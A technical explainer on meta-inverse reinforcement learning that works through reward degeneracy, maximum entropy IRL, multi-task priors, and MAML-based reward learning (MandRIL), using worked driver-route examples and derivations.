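# Meta-inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from one or a few demonstrations

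## Why a few demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

Meta-inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers the goal behind a behaviour from very few examples of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the recorded behaviour of an expert, who may be a person or another program, and looks for the reward function that the expert appears to be maximising. The "meta" part comes from meta-learning, which uses experience with many related tasks to learn a new task faster.

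Researchers infer rewards because they are hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole using camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. Showing the task is often easier than specifying it, but IRL usually needs many demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of opening doors, where recording an expert on every type of door knob would cost too much. One or two demonstrations are more realistic, but an enormous range of rewards is consistent with them.

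### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the total reward of that trajectory, its return, is

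R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

An optimal policy is one whose expected return is as high as possible.

A demonstration is one trajectory recorded from an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a set of demonstrations and a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function, and estimates the reward function r. A task is an environment together with one reward function, so two different errands in the same house are two tasks.

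### Rewards that fit equally well

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified degeneracy as the key difficulty: the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same return, so any demonstration is optimal, as Gleave and Habryka (2018) note in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

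Potential-based shaping is a less trivial source of ambiguity. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, let the reward depend on the next state as well, and set

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, subtracts it, and the same happens at every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, plus a term at the end of the trajectory that vanishes if Φ is zero in terminal states. The agent cannot change its starting state, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies, and that no change beyond shaping and multiplication by a positive number is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

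Shaping does no harm if the goal is only a good policy in the same environment. Rewards that differ in states the expert never visited can cause problems. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined even with infinitely many demonstrations, which depends on how the expert behaves. A noisy expert, who takes every action with some probability, eventually reveals a preference in every reachable state. The demonstrations then determine the reward except for shaping, changes on transitions that can never occur, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave their average unchanged. A strictly optimal expert reveals far less, because the reward in states the expert doesn't visit can take any values that don't make a detour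 into those states attractive.

Some of the ambiguity is permanent, but some would disappear with enough demonstrations from an expert who sometimes acts suboptimally. Few-shot reward inference mostly deals with the second kind.

### Maximum entropy IRL

The most widely used way of choosing among the candidates assumes a noisy expert. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probability distribution over whole trajectories in which a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises:

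p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The name comes from another way to derive the formula. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance driven or tolls paid. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average feature totals. The one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, has this exponential form, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints.

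Fitting the reward is now ordinary maximum likelihood. Let θ stand for the reward's parameters. The loss for one demonstration is −log p(τ), which equals log Z − R(τ). Its gradient has two parts. Differentiating log Z gives the average of the return's gradient over trajectories that the current reward would produce, and differentiating R(τ) gives the same quantity along the demonstration. Xu and colleagues write the result in terms of state visitations, that is, how often each state-action pair turns up:

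gradient of the loss = (∂r/∂θ) × (expected visitations − demonstrated visitations)

Each descent step therefore raises the reward where the expert went more often than the current model predicts and lowers it where the expert went less often. Learning stops when the predicted visitations match the demonstrated ones as closely as the form of the reward allows. Most of the computation goes into the expected visitations, because every new reward requires a new policy. A program can compute them exactly in small environments with known transitions, but larger environments need approximations such as adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from the learner.

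When transitions are random, the plain formula can attribute chance outcomes to the expert's choices. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, it makes an expert who discounts the future enough appear to favour a shortcut that leads to a loss of 100 half the time, even though a safe road always has the higher expected return. The causal version, introduced by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, avoids this by making the probability of each action depend only on what the expert could have known when acting, and not on the chance outcomes that follow.

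The noisy-expert assumption rules out the zero reward. If r = 0 everywhere, all trajectories are equally likely (leaving random transitions aside), which poorly explains an expert who keeps doing the same thing. However, *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the assumption does not make the reward unique.

### Three routes and one demonstration

Suppose a driver can get to work by route A, B or C, and a single recorded trip goes along A. Write a, b and c for the total reward of each route. The maximum entropy model gives

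p(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)).

At the start all three rewards are zero and each route has probability one third. Demonstrated visitations are 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient step raises a and lowers b and c. It never stops doing so. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a is 1 − p(A), which stays positive for every finite reward. Holding b and c at zero, the numbers run like this:

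| Reward of A | Probability of A | Log-likelihood of the one trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | −1.099 |
| 1 | 57.6% | −0.551 |
| 3 | 90.9% | −0.095 |
| 5 | 98.7% | −0.013 |
| 10 | 99.99% | −0.0001 |

The likelihood keeps rising slowly as a grows without limit, so no value of a is best. The fitted model describes a driver who would put up with almost anything to take route A, but one trip is weak evidence for such a strong preference.

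If route A is blocked, the recorded trip does not determine how likely the driver is to take B or C. The trip's likelihood depends on b and c only through the sum exp(b) + exp(c), so any two rewards with the same a and the same sum fit equally well. Suppose a = 5 throughout. When b = c = 0, the sum is 2, and the model gives B and C equal probability once A is blocked. When b = 0.69 and c = −4.6, the sum is again 2 and the recorded trip is just as likely, but the model now gives B a probability of 99.5%. Swapping b and c leaves the sum unchanged but gives C a probability of 99.5%.

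An algorithm will still return an answer, but that answer depends on its starting point. Gradient descent started from zeros lowers b and c equally and ends with them tied. If B starts slightly ahead of C, small steps keep it ahead. This dependence is a defect when the starting point is arbitrary, but methods that learn the starting point exploit it.

More trips would help if the driver does not always take the same route. Suppose that in 100 trips the driver takes A 90 times, B 7 times and C 3 times. The maximum likelihood fit then puts the reward of A above that of B by log(90/7), about 2.6, and B above C by log(7/3), about 0.85. The fit leaves undetermined only a constant added to all three rewards, which does not affect the choice probabilities. But only the rare trips along B or C give information about those two routes, and at these rates the driver first takes C on about the 33rd trip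 on average.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d features, with a cap on the size of the weights. It proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In deterministic environments, where some reward in the class explains the expert, no estimator can beat an error of order d/n. This rate is better than those in earlier IRL results, but it guarantees little when n = 1.

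The theorem's error measure weights each direction in reward space by how strongly behaviour responds to it. For a driver with a = 5 and b = c = 0, a mistake in the difference between b and c counts about a fiftieth as much as it would for a driver who chose routes at random. An estimate can therefore have a low error and still be useless for predicting whether the driver will take B or C when A is closed. The guarantee also holds only above a minimum number of demonstrations, which grows as the weakest response to any direction shrinks.

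The cap on the weights stops the reward of route A from growing without limit, but it adds an assumption. That assumption, rather than the demonstration, determines how B compares with C. If the cap treats the routes alike, the best fit is b = c. Any method that gives an answer relies on some reward prior, meaning a view of which rewards are plausible before the demonstration is observed. Xu and colleagues observe that many earlier IRL systems supplied this prior through a short list of features, which someone had to design by hand for each new problem.

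### Learning the prior from other tasks

Meta-learning is a way to learn the prior from data. It assumes that the training tasks and any future task come from the same distribution. In meta-training, the learner sees demonstrations of many tasks and learns what their rewards have in common. In meta-test, it must infer the reward of a new task from one or a few demonstrations. Xu and colleagues argue that this is feasible because the rewards that matter for a family of tasks are a tiny part of all the rewards that could be defined on raw observations. For example, a home robot may have a different destination in each task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people.

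Xu and colleagues split each training task's demonstrations into two sets with no overlap. The learner adapts its reward to one set and is then scored on how likely that reward makes the demonstrations in the other. Meta-training adjusts the prior to increase this likelihood. Without the split, a learner could score almost perfectly by pushing the reward of the demonstrated route towards infinity, the failure described above.

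The driver example shows how the split helps. Suppose C is a toll road, A and B are free, and the meta-training data cover a few hundred drivers. For some of them, the evaluation part includes trips that start across the river, where A is not an option. A reward that only raises the value of A predicts those trips badly. A reward inferred by treating a trip along A as a sign of dislike for tolls predicts them well, provided that drivers who take A do tend to avoid tolls. The learned prior then favours B over C for a new driver who has demonstrated only one trip along A, if A is closed. This preference comes from the other drivers' data, so the inference is only as good as the assumption that the new driver resembles them.

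Meta-IRL aims to infer a reward from a prior and a few demonstrations. A good prior is one that adapts well, so learning it differs from fitting one compromise reward to all the training tasks at once. The inferred reward does not have to match the true reward's exact values. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) define success as inferring a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, so the two can differ by shaping.

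Like meta-inverse reinforcement learning, one-shot imitation learning trains on many tasks and then receives a single demonstration of a new one, but it returns a policy and no reward. Gleave and Habryka describe two versions from 2017. One extends behavioural cloning, which fits actions to states by supervised learning. The other trains a policy against a classifier that receives an encoded summary of the demonstration. Gleave and Habryka also apply the term to their own method, although it infers a reward. A policy may be enough if the new task takes place in the same surroundings as the demonstration.

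Yu and colleagues argue that a reward is more useful than a copied policy when the task stays the same but the environment's dynamics change. In their view, the copied policy cannot adapt, whereas the reward still defines the task and can be used to train a new policy. For example, if a policy has learned to turn left for route A, that turn no longer helps once the road is closed.

This advantage holds only under certain conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, and the data cannot distinguish rewards with the same average over outcomes, then the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Restricting the form of the reward helps. Gleave and Toyer show that in a deterministic environment whose states are suitably linked, two rewards that depend only on the state and produce the same maximum entropy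 policy can differ only by a constant. But this result requires knowing the expert's whole policy, and one demonstration shows only a small part of it.

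## Pulling each task's reward toward a shared average

The simplest prior on rewards that an algorithm can learn from other tasks is an average. If most drivers in a city dislike tolls, a new driver probably does too. The algorithm can start from the typical driver's reward and change it only as much as needed to explain the new driver's trips.

### Bayesian models of many tasks

Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability instead of picking one. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This requires the researcher to choose a prior. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) have the researcher choose a hyperprior instead, a probability distribution over possible priors. Each task's reward is drawn from a common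 but unknown prior, so demonstrations of many tasks give information about both the individual rewards and the common prior.

In the version for small environments, a reward function is a list of non-negative numbers, one per state, that sum to one. The expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)), where Q is the best expected return after that action and c measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. Both the rewards and c may vary from task to task.

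Fitting this model takes a lot of computation. The most basic algorithm draws K candidate priors from the hyperprior. For each candidate, it draws a reward for each of the M tasks, works out the optimal behaviour, and computes how likely the recorded demonstration is. The candidate's weight is the product of these likelihoods over all tasks. With 1,000 candidates and 20 tasks, the algorithm must solve 20,000 planning problems. Most of this computation is wasted, because a candidate gets a useful weight only if its randomly drawn rewards happen to suit all the tasks. Samplers that improve a candidate through small random changes waste less, but they still have to plan again after each change to a reward.

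Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also tried a prior on how close to optimal the expert is, which let them bound the number of samples. For a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values after K samples is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.7, and values can reach 20. Halving the bound takes a little over four times as many samples. The algorithm must also score every sampled policy against every candidate reward. Most applications have infinite sets of rewards, which the bound does not directly cover.

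The experiments were small and used randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. The multi-task model produced better policies than a model that assumed all the demonstrations shared a single reward. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. This is early evidence that a shared prior can help when each task has only one demonstration. However, the test conditions were very favourable, because the tasks came from the same kind of hierarchical model that the algorithm assumed.

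Related methods do not need to be told which demonstrations belong together. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, sort demonstrations into groups, infer one reward per group, and infer the number of groups from the data. They tested this on a 10×10 grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an expert who seeks red objects and avoids blue ones and half from an expert with the opposite preferences. The algorithm sorted all 20 correctly in 134 seconds. With three kinds of expert, it found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the wrong group, because two of the experts behaved too similarly on that grid.

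The inferred rewards were much less accurate than the sorting. With each weight vector scaled to length one, the average distance between true and inferred weights was 1.355, close to the 1.414 between two vectors at right angles. The figure for a single reward fitted to everyone was 1.194, although Katupilla and Lakshminath caution that the two figures measure different things. Grouping also shares data only within a group, so the other demonstrators' data doesn't help infer the reward of someone with unusual tastes.

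### A baseline reward for one demonstrator

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, started from a practical shortage. A patient in rehabilitation cannot follow the same instruction thousands of times, but the same patient can follow several different instructions. Li and Burdick assume that each demonstrator has a baseline reward r_b(s) for every state, such as the effort of holding a posture, and changes it as little as possible to suit the task at hand. Their algorithm fits the baseline and all the task rewards r_i together by minimising

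(how badly r_i explains the demonstrations of task i) + (how far r_i is from r_b),

summed over tasks. Neural networks represent the rewards, and the second term compares their outputs state by state. The printed derivation appears to have this term's sign reversed, since it makes a task reward more probable the further it lies from the baseline. The stated aim and the results make sense only with the opposite sign.

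Li and Burdick tried four measures of distance on simulated terrain, where crossing hills is costly and each task has a different goal. They generated ten random worlds, varied the number of tasks from 1 to 16 and the demonstrations per task from 1 to 10, and measured the correlation between the learned and the true reward. Sharing a baseline improved accuracy considerably. The Huber loss did best on average. It grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones, so it tolerates a few large departures from the baseline, such as a goal state with a much higher reward. A measure based on entropy did very badly, probably because this entropy is low whenever the difference at one state is much larger than all the others, so penalising it doesn't limit how large that difference becomes.

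The patient data are harder to interpret. People with spinal cord injuries sat on a force sensor and shifted their weight in the directions that a physician called out. Each of the six experiments had one session without electrical stimulation of the spinal cord and one with it. Li and Burdick divided the sensor's surface into a 100×100 grid and added eight directions of movement, which gave 80,000 states. They correlated each inferred reward with an ideal reward for the instruction. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, and 41 of the 100 were negative.

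Li and Burdick conclude that the patients' ability to follow instructions varied by direction. Poorly inferred rewards would produce the same numbers. Nobody knows the patients' true rewards, and the reported results include no comparison with rewards inferred without sharing, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is correct. The support for a shared baseline comes from the simulation, where the tasks actually had identical terrain costs.

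### One weight vector per task

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of their paper, brought the shared average into maximum causal entropy IRL. This avoids sampling over rewards altogether. The reward of task i is a weighted sum of features, θ_i · F(s, a), and each task keeps its own weight vector θ_i. Training maximises

log-likelihood of task i's demonstrations − (λ/2) ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

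where θ̄ is the mean of the weight vectors over all tasks and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the pull. The gradient is

F(τ_i) − F(π_i) − λ(θ_i − θ̄).

F(τ_i) stands for the average feature totals in the demonstrations, and F(π_i) stands for the expected feature totals under the policy that the current reward produces. Their difference is the usual maximum entropy update, and the last term pulls the weights toward the mean.

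Each round of training computes a policy for every task, compares its feature totals with the demonstrated ones, and takes a gradient step. It then recalculates θ̄ from the new weights, so nobody has to supply the mean in advance. Compared with running IRL separately on each task, this adds only an average and a subtraction.

The paper's formula for the loss adds the penalty to the log-likelihood instead of subtracting it. Maximising that expression would push the tasks' rewards apart, and minimising it would make the demonstrations as unlikely as possible. The printed gradient has the correct minus sign, so the error is only in the loss formula.

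The penalty can be read as a Bayesian prior. If each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on the corresponding entry of θ̄, with variance 1/λ, the log-prior is −(λ/2)‖θ_i − θ̄‖² plus a constant. The training objective is then the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and its maximum is the most probable weight vector. The prior's precision, or inverse variance, is λ, so a large λ means that a task's weights are rarely far from the mean. When the log-likelihood is summed over demonstrations, the data gradually outweigh the prior as demonstrations accumulate. The printed gradient averages over demonstrations instead, so the prior's relative influence stays the same however many there are.

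The driver with routes A, B and C shows what the penalty does to a single demonstration. Suppose other drivers' rewards average 0 for A, 0 for B and −2 for the toll road C, and the new driver has recorded one trip along A. Maximising the penalised likelihood gives these results:

| λ | Reward of A | Probability of A | Probability of B if A is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.35 | 98% | 72% |
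| 0.1 | 1.23 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 63% | 85% |
| Average driver, no trip observed | 0 | 47% | 88% |

The reward of A now stays finite, and the fitted driver prefers B to C. In the last column, however, the preference for B weakens as λ falls, even though the trip contains no evidence against B in particular. This happens because the trip becomes more likely as the sum exp(b) + exp(c) shrinks, and lowering b shrinks the sum more than lowering c by the same small amount, since exp(b) is the larger term.

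This happens because the penalty treats the three rewards as unrelated. It can carry over the fact that the average driver avoids tolls, but not a pattern such as "drivers who take A avoid tolls more than most", unless a feature for tolls is already part of the reward.

### The gridworld results

Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9×9 grid whose cells contain walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Three reward functions assign the same rewards to dirt, grass and lava. Reward A also assigns a positive reward to silver and a neutral one to gold, B does the reverse, and A+B assigns a positive reward to both.

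One of the three served as the new task, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations, while the other two had 1,000 each. The algorithm did not know which cells contained which objects and had to learn a separate reward for every cell. Gleave and Habryka compared it with single-task IRL, which used only the new task's demonstrations, and with pooling, which fitted one reward to all the demonstrations together. They ran everything with five random seeds and scored each inferred reward by the true return of the policy that is optimal for it. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals, rounded:

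| New task | Demonstrations | Single-task | Pooled | Shared average | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | −463 ± 12 | −475 ± 1 | 358 |
| A | 1 | −326 ± 312 | −467 ± 14 | 222 ± 445 | 358 |
| A | 2 | −267 ± 374 | −463 ± 12 | 353 ± 10 | 358 |
| A | 100 | 121 ± 613 | −432 ± 62 | 355 ± 0.1 | 358 |
| B | 1 | −228 ± 248 | −463 ± 40 | 23 ± 688 | 358 |
| B | 2 | −294 ± 246 | −463 ± 41 | 339 ± 52 | 358 |
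| A+B | 0 | – | 360 ± 0.2 | −20 ± 4 | 363 |
| A+B | 1 | −249 ± 327 | 360 ± 0.2 | 355 ± 2 | 363 |

With two demonstrations, the shared average led to a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and several of its runs still had negative returns after 100. The abstract calls the result one-shot learning, which is true of the best runs. With a single demonstration, the intervals on A and B are very wide, so some runs must have failed badly.

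Pooling never produced a positive return on A or B. The new task supplied at most 100 of 2,100 demonstrations, so the fitted reward mostly reflected the other two tasks. But on A+B, which is a compromise between the two old tasks, pooling did slightly better than the shared average at every sample size, because a policy that is optimal for A or for B is already nearly optimal for A+B.

In the rows with no demonstrations of A, the penalty alone determines A's weights, which settle at the mean of the weights for B and A+B. Gold has value in both of those tasks but is worth nothing under A. Two demonstrations raised the return from −475 to 353, so the algorithm was doing more than reusing what it had learned from the other tasks.

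The test was easy in other respects. All three tasks used the same map and each weight belonged to a cell, so the shared average recorded where the lava was, not that lava is bad, and would be useless on a different map. The demonstrations were also synthetic, generated by exactly the kind of noisy expert that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes.

### How strong the pull should be

Gleave and Habryka varied λ between 0.01 and 1. With few demonstrations, results differed widely between seeds at both 0.01 and 1. One would expect this at 0.01, where the prior is too weak to settle what the data leave open. Gleave and Habryka suggest that the strong prior at 1 makes the result depend heavily on which demonstrations of the other tasks the algorithm received. They used 0.1 for the main results because it had the highest mean and the lowest variance. Since they chose it on the same gridworld, those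 results probably overstate the method's performance slightly.

The choice of λ matters less as data accumulate, and by 20 demonstrations every value gave near-optimal policies. With only one or two demonstrations, λ amounts to a guess about how much tasks differ, and setting λ too high most hurts a new task that is far from the average.

Using a single λ also assumes that tasks differ equally in every direction. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead learn from the data which directions matter. They replace the average with a small set of k basis functions shared by all agents, and describe each agent's action preferences as a weighted mix of them. For the commuting driver, one basis function might correspond to avoiding tolls. Seeing the driver avoid one toll would then raise the weight on that function, and so raise the predicted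 probability that the driver avoids other tolls. The Gaussian penalty could not generalize this way in the three-route example.

The method also reduces the amount of planning computation, which limited the Bayesian models. Tran and colleagues assume that the average reward in each state, under some fixed reference policy, is known. This assumption rules out shaping and makes the reward a linear function of the logarithm of the policy, plus a constant term. They can therefore convert each of the k basis functions into a reward once and mix the results, instead of solving a separate problem for each of N agents. In their experiments, running time grew as N to the power 0.21, so doubling the number of agents added about 16%. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times faster than one that handled each agent separately.

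An agent need not have visited every state, as long as each state it missed was visited by agents that differ enough from one another to reveal all the shared components. Tran and colleagues prove their guarantees for an exact version of the method, but their experiments leave out a normalising term. When they compared the two versions, leaving out the term had little or no effect on the recovered rewards.

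Other work keeps a common reward but separates it from each task's own reward. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) assumes the task-specific part is known and learns only the part common to all tasks, by training classifiers with shared weights to tell experts from learners. Its experiments suggest that the shared part transfers well only after training on a variety of tasks. The method suits a robot that has a known task and must learn unwritten rules of conduct, but not a demonstration whose purpose is unknown. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) handles demonstrations of unknown purpose with a two-part reward. One part recognises expert behaviour across variations of a task, and the other guides the agent back when it strays into states that no expert visited. In tests on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, it had the highest mean success rate on eight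 and beat the strongest baseline for each task by an average of 24.7 percentage points.

### Why the penalty does not suit neural networks

The penalty on θ_i works because the reward is linear, so weight vectors that are close together give similar rewards, and the mean of two weight vectors gives the mean of their rewards. Neural networks have neither property. Gleave and Habryka point out that a small change in some parameters can alter the reward greatly, while a large change in others barely affects it.

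The mean of the parameters can also give a reward that suits none of the tasks. For example, the smallest two-layer network, r(x) = u · v · x, gives the reward 6x both when u = 2, v = 3 and when u = −2, v = −3. Two tasks with these networks have identical goals, but their parameters are far apart, so the penalty pulls both toward their mean, u = v = 0, where the reward is zero everywhere.

Li and Burdick avoided this by comparing the networks' outputs, but that requires choosing which states to compare them on. Comparing them on every state is impossible when the states are camera images, and comparing them only on visited states leaves the reward unconstrained everywhere else. Gleave and Habryka proposed dropping the penalty when the reward is a neural network and instead learning a starting point from which a few gradient steps reach each task's reward.

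## Learning a starting point for the reward network

In the network r(x) = u · v · x, the mean of two good solutions was u = v = 0. Gradient descent can't learn from that starting point, because the derivatives of the reward with respect to u and v are both zero there. From u = 2, v = 3, a small step can raise or lower the reward to fit the demonstrations. A good starting point is therefore one that gradient descent can quickly improve, even if its initial reward suits none of the tasks.

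### Model-agnostic meta-learning

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) turned this idea into a general training method, usually called MAML. The method is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model trained by gradient descent. The paper applies it to regression, image classification and reinforcement learning.

Let θ stand for the shared starting parameters and L_T for the loss on task T. The inner step adapts the parameters to one task:

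φ_T = θ − α∇L_T(θ)

The number α is the inner step size. The outer step then changes the start so that the adapted parameters do better on fresh data from the same task:

θ ← θ − β Σ_T ∇_θ L_T(φ_T)

Here β is the outer step size, and the sum runs over a batch of tasks. The loss is evaluated at φ_T, but the gradient is taken with respect to θ. By the chain rule, each task contributes

(I − αH_T) ∇L_T(φ_T).

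Here I is the identity matrix, and H_T is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss at θ, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as θ changes. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that needs less computation because it drops the Hessian and uses ∇L_T(φ_T) alone.

### Two tasks with different curvature

A small example shows why this differs from training on all tasks at once. Suppose a model has a single parameter φ, and each task's loss is ½a(φ − c)², where c is the best value of φ for that task and a sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. Task 1 has a = 1 and c = 0, task 2 has a = 9 and c = 10, and the inner step size is 0.1.

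Averaged training minimises the sum of the two losses before any adaptation. It settles at 9, close to the optimum of task 2, the steeper task. But the starting point matters less for task 2, because one inner step multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − 0.1a, which is 0.1 for task 2 and 0.9 for task 1.

MAML takes this into account. The total loss after one step is

½ · 0.81 · θ² + ½ · 0.09 · (θ − 10)²,

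which is smallest at θ = 1. The first-order version stops at 5, because it counts the shrinking factor once instead of twice.

| Training | Start | Total loss before the step | Task 1 after | Task 2 after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 9 | 45 | 32.805 | 0.045 | 32.85 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 10.125 | 1.125 | 11.25 |
| Full MAML | 1 | 365 | 0.405 | 3.645 | 4.05 |

The starting point that performs best after adaptation performs by far the worst without it. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) derives the same pattern for linear regression, where the MAML solution is a matrix-weighted average of the task optima. The example is easier than real reward inference because its inner step uses the task's exact loss, while a single demonstration gives only a noisy estimate of that loss's gradient.

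In a model with more parameters, the starting point also determines which rewards change together. For the driver with free routes A and B and toll route C, suppose the network gives each free route a reward of h · w and the toll route −h · w. The settings h = 1, w = 1 and h = 3, w = ⅓ produce identical rewards, and both give B a probability of 88% if A is closed. After the driver makes one trip along A, a step of size 1 updates w while h stays fixed. The probability of B if A is closed rises to 90% in the first setting and 99% in the second. If drivers who take A tend to avoid tolls, a larger h will predict the held-out trips better.

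### MandRIL step by step

Xu and colleagues applied MAML to maximum entropy IRL and called the result Meta Reward and Intention Learning, or MandRIL. The model is now a network that maps observations to rewards, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of demonstrations. For each task in a batch, meta-training does the following:

1. Take a few demonstrations and count how often they visit each state-action pair.
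2. Compute the maximum entropy policy for the current reward by dynamic programming, which works out values backwards from later steps to earlier ones. From that policy, compute the expected visitations.
3. Subtract the demonstrated visitations from the expected ones. This difference is the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward. Backpropagation through the network converts it into a gradient for the parameters.
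4. Take an inner step along that gradient to get the adapted reward.
5. Solve the planning problem again under the adapted reward, and compare its expected visitations with other demonstrations of the same task.
6. Differentiate this second loss through the inner step to find how the start should change.

The outer step adds up the results over the batch and updates the starting point. If the true rewards of the training tasks are available, the algorithm can use exact expert visitations instead of counts from demonstrations, which removes sampling noise from meta-training.

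At meta-test, the algorithm runs only the first four steps. It starts from the learned parameters and repeats the inner step on the new task's demonstrations. The result is a reward function, so it can also score observations from a rearranged environment.

### The gradient of the outer step

Suppose there are n state-action pairs. The network's output is then a list of n rewards, r_θ. Write J(θ) for the matrix ∂r_θ/∂θ, with one row per parameter and one column per state-action pair. Each entry says how much a small change in that parameter changes that reward. Let m(θ) be the list of expected visitations under r_θ, and let μ_tr and μ_test be the demonstrated visitations in the two sets of demonstrations. The gradient for the inner step is

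∇L_tr(θ) = J(θ) (m(θ) − μ_tr),

and the adapted parameters are φ = θ − α∇L_tr(θ). The chain rule gives the gradient for the outer step:

∇_θ L_test(φ) = (I − αH) J(φ) (m(φ) − μ_test)

The last factor is the error on the held-out demonstrations. J(φ) converts it from rewards to adapted parameters, and I − αH converts it from adapted parameters to starting parameters.

H is the derivative of the inner gradient. Both J(θ) and m(θ) depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

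H = Σ_i (m_i(θ) − μ_tr,i) ∂²r_i/∂θ² + J(θ) C J(θ)ᵀ

The sum runs over state-action pairs, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The first term comes from the curvature of the network and is zero if the reward is linear in the network's parameters. In the second term, C is an n × n matrix whose entry C_ij = ∂m_i/∂r_j measures how much the expected visits to pair i change when the reward of pair j rises.

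This matrix has a simple form. Let μ_i(τ) be the number of times trajectory τ visits pair i, with discounting included if there is any. The total reward of the trajectory is then Σ_i r_i μ_i(τ), and its maximum entropy probability p(τ) is the exponential of that sum divided by Z. Raising r_j affects both the exponential and Z:

∂p(τ)/∂r_j = p(τ) (μ_j(τ) − m_j)

Trajectories that visit j more than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying by μ_i(τ) and summing over trajectories gives

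C_ij = E[μ_i μ_j] − m_i m_j = Cov(μ_i, μ_j).

So C is the covariance matrix of the visitations.

### Diagonal or full covariance

The main formula in Xu and colleagues has a diagonal matrix D in place of this matrix, keeping only the entries ∂m_i/∂r_i. Their appendix derives D with an incomplete chain rule. A parameter affects the expected visits to state-action pair i through the rewards of all pairs, but the derivation includes only the effect through pair i's own reward. The appendix then differentiates the visitations with respect to the whole reward and correctly obtains the full covariance. The two results agree only if visits to different pairs are uncorrelated, which is almost never true of a path.

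In the three-route example, equal rewards give each route probability 1/3, so each diagonal entry of C is 2/9 and every other entry is −1/9. Raising all three rewards by the same small amount doesn't change the probabilities, so each row of C sums to zero. Keeping only the diagonal loses this property, so the diagonal matrix predicts that the same increase would bring more visits to every route, although the driver still makes only one trip.

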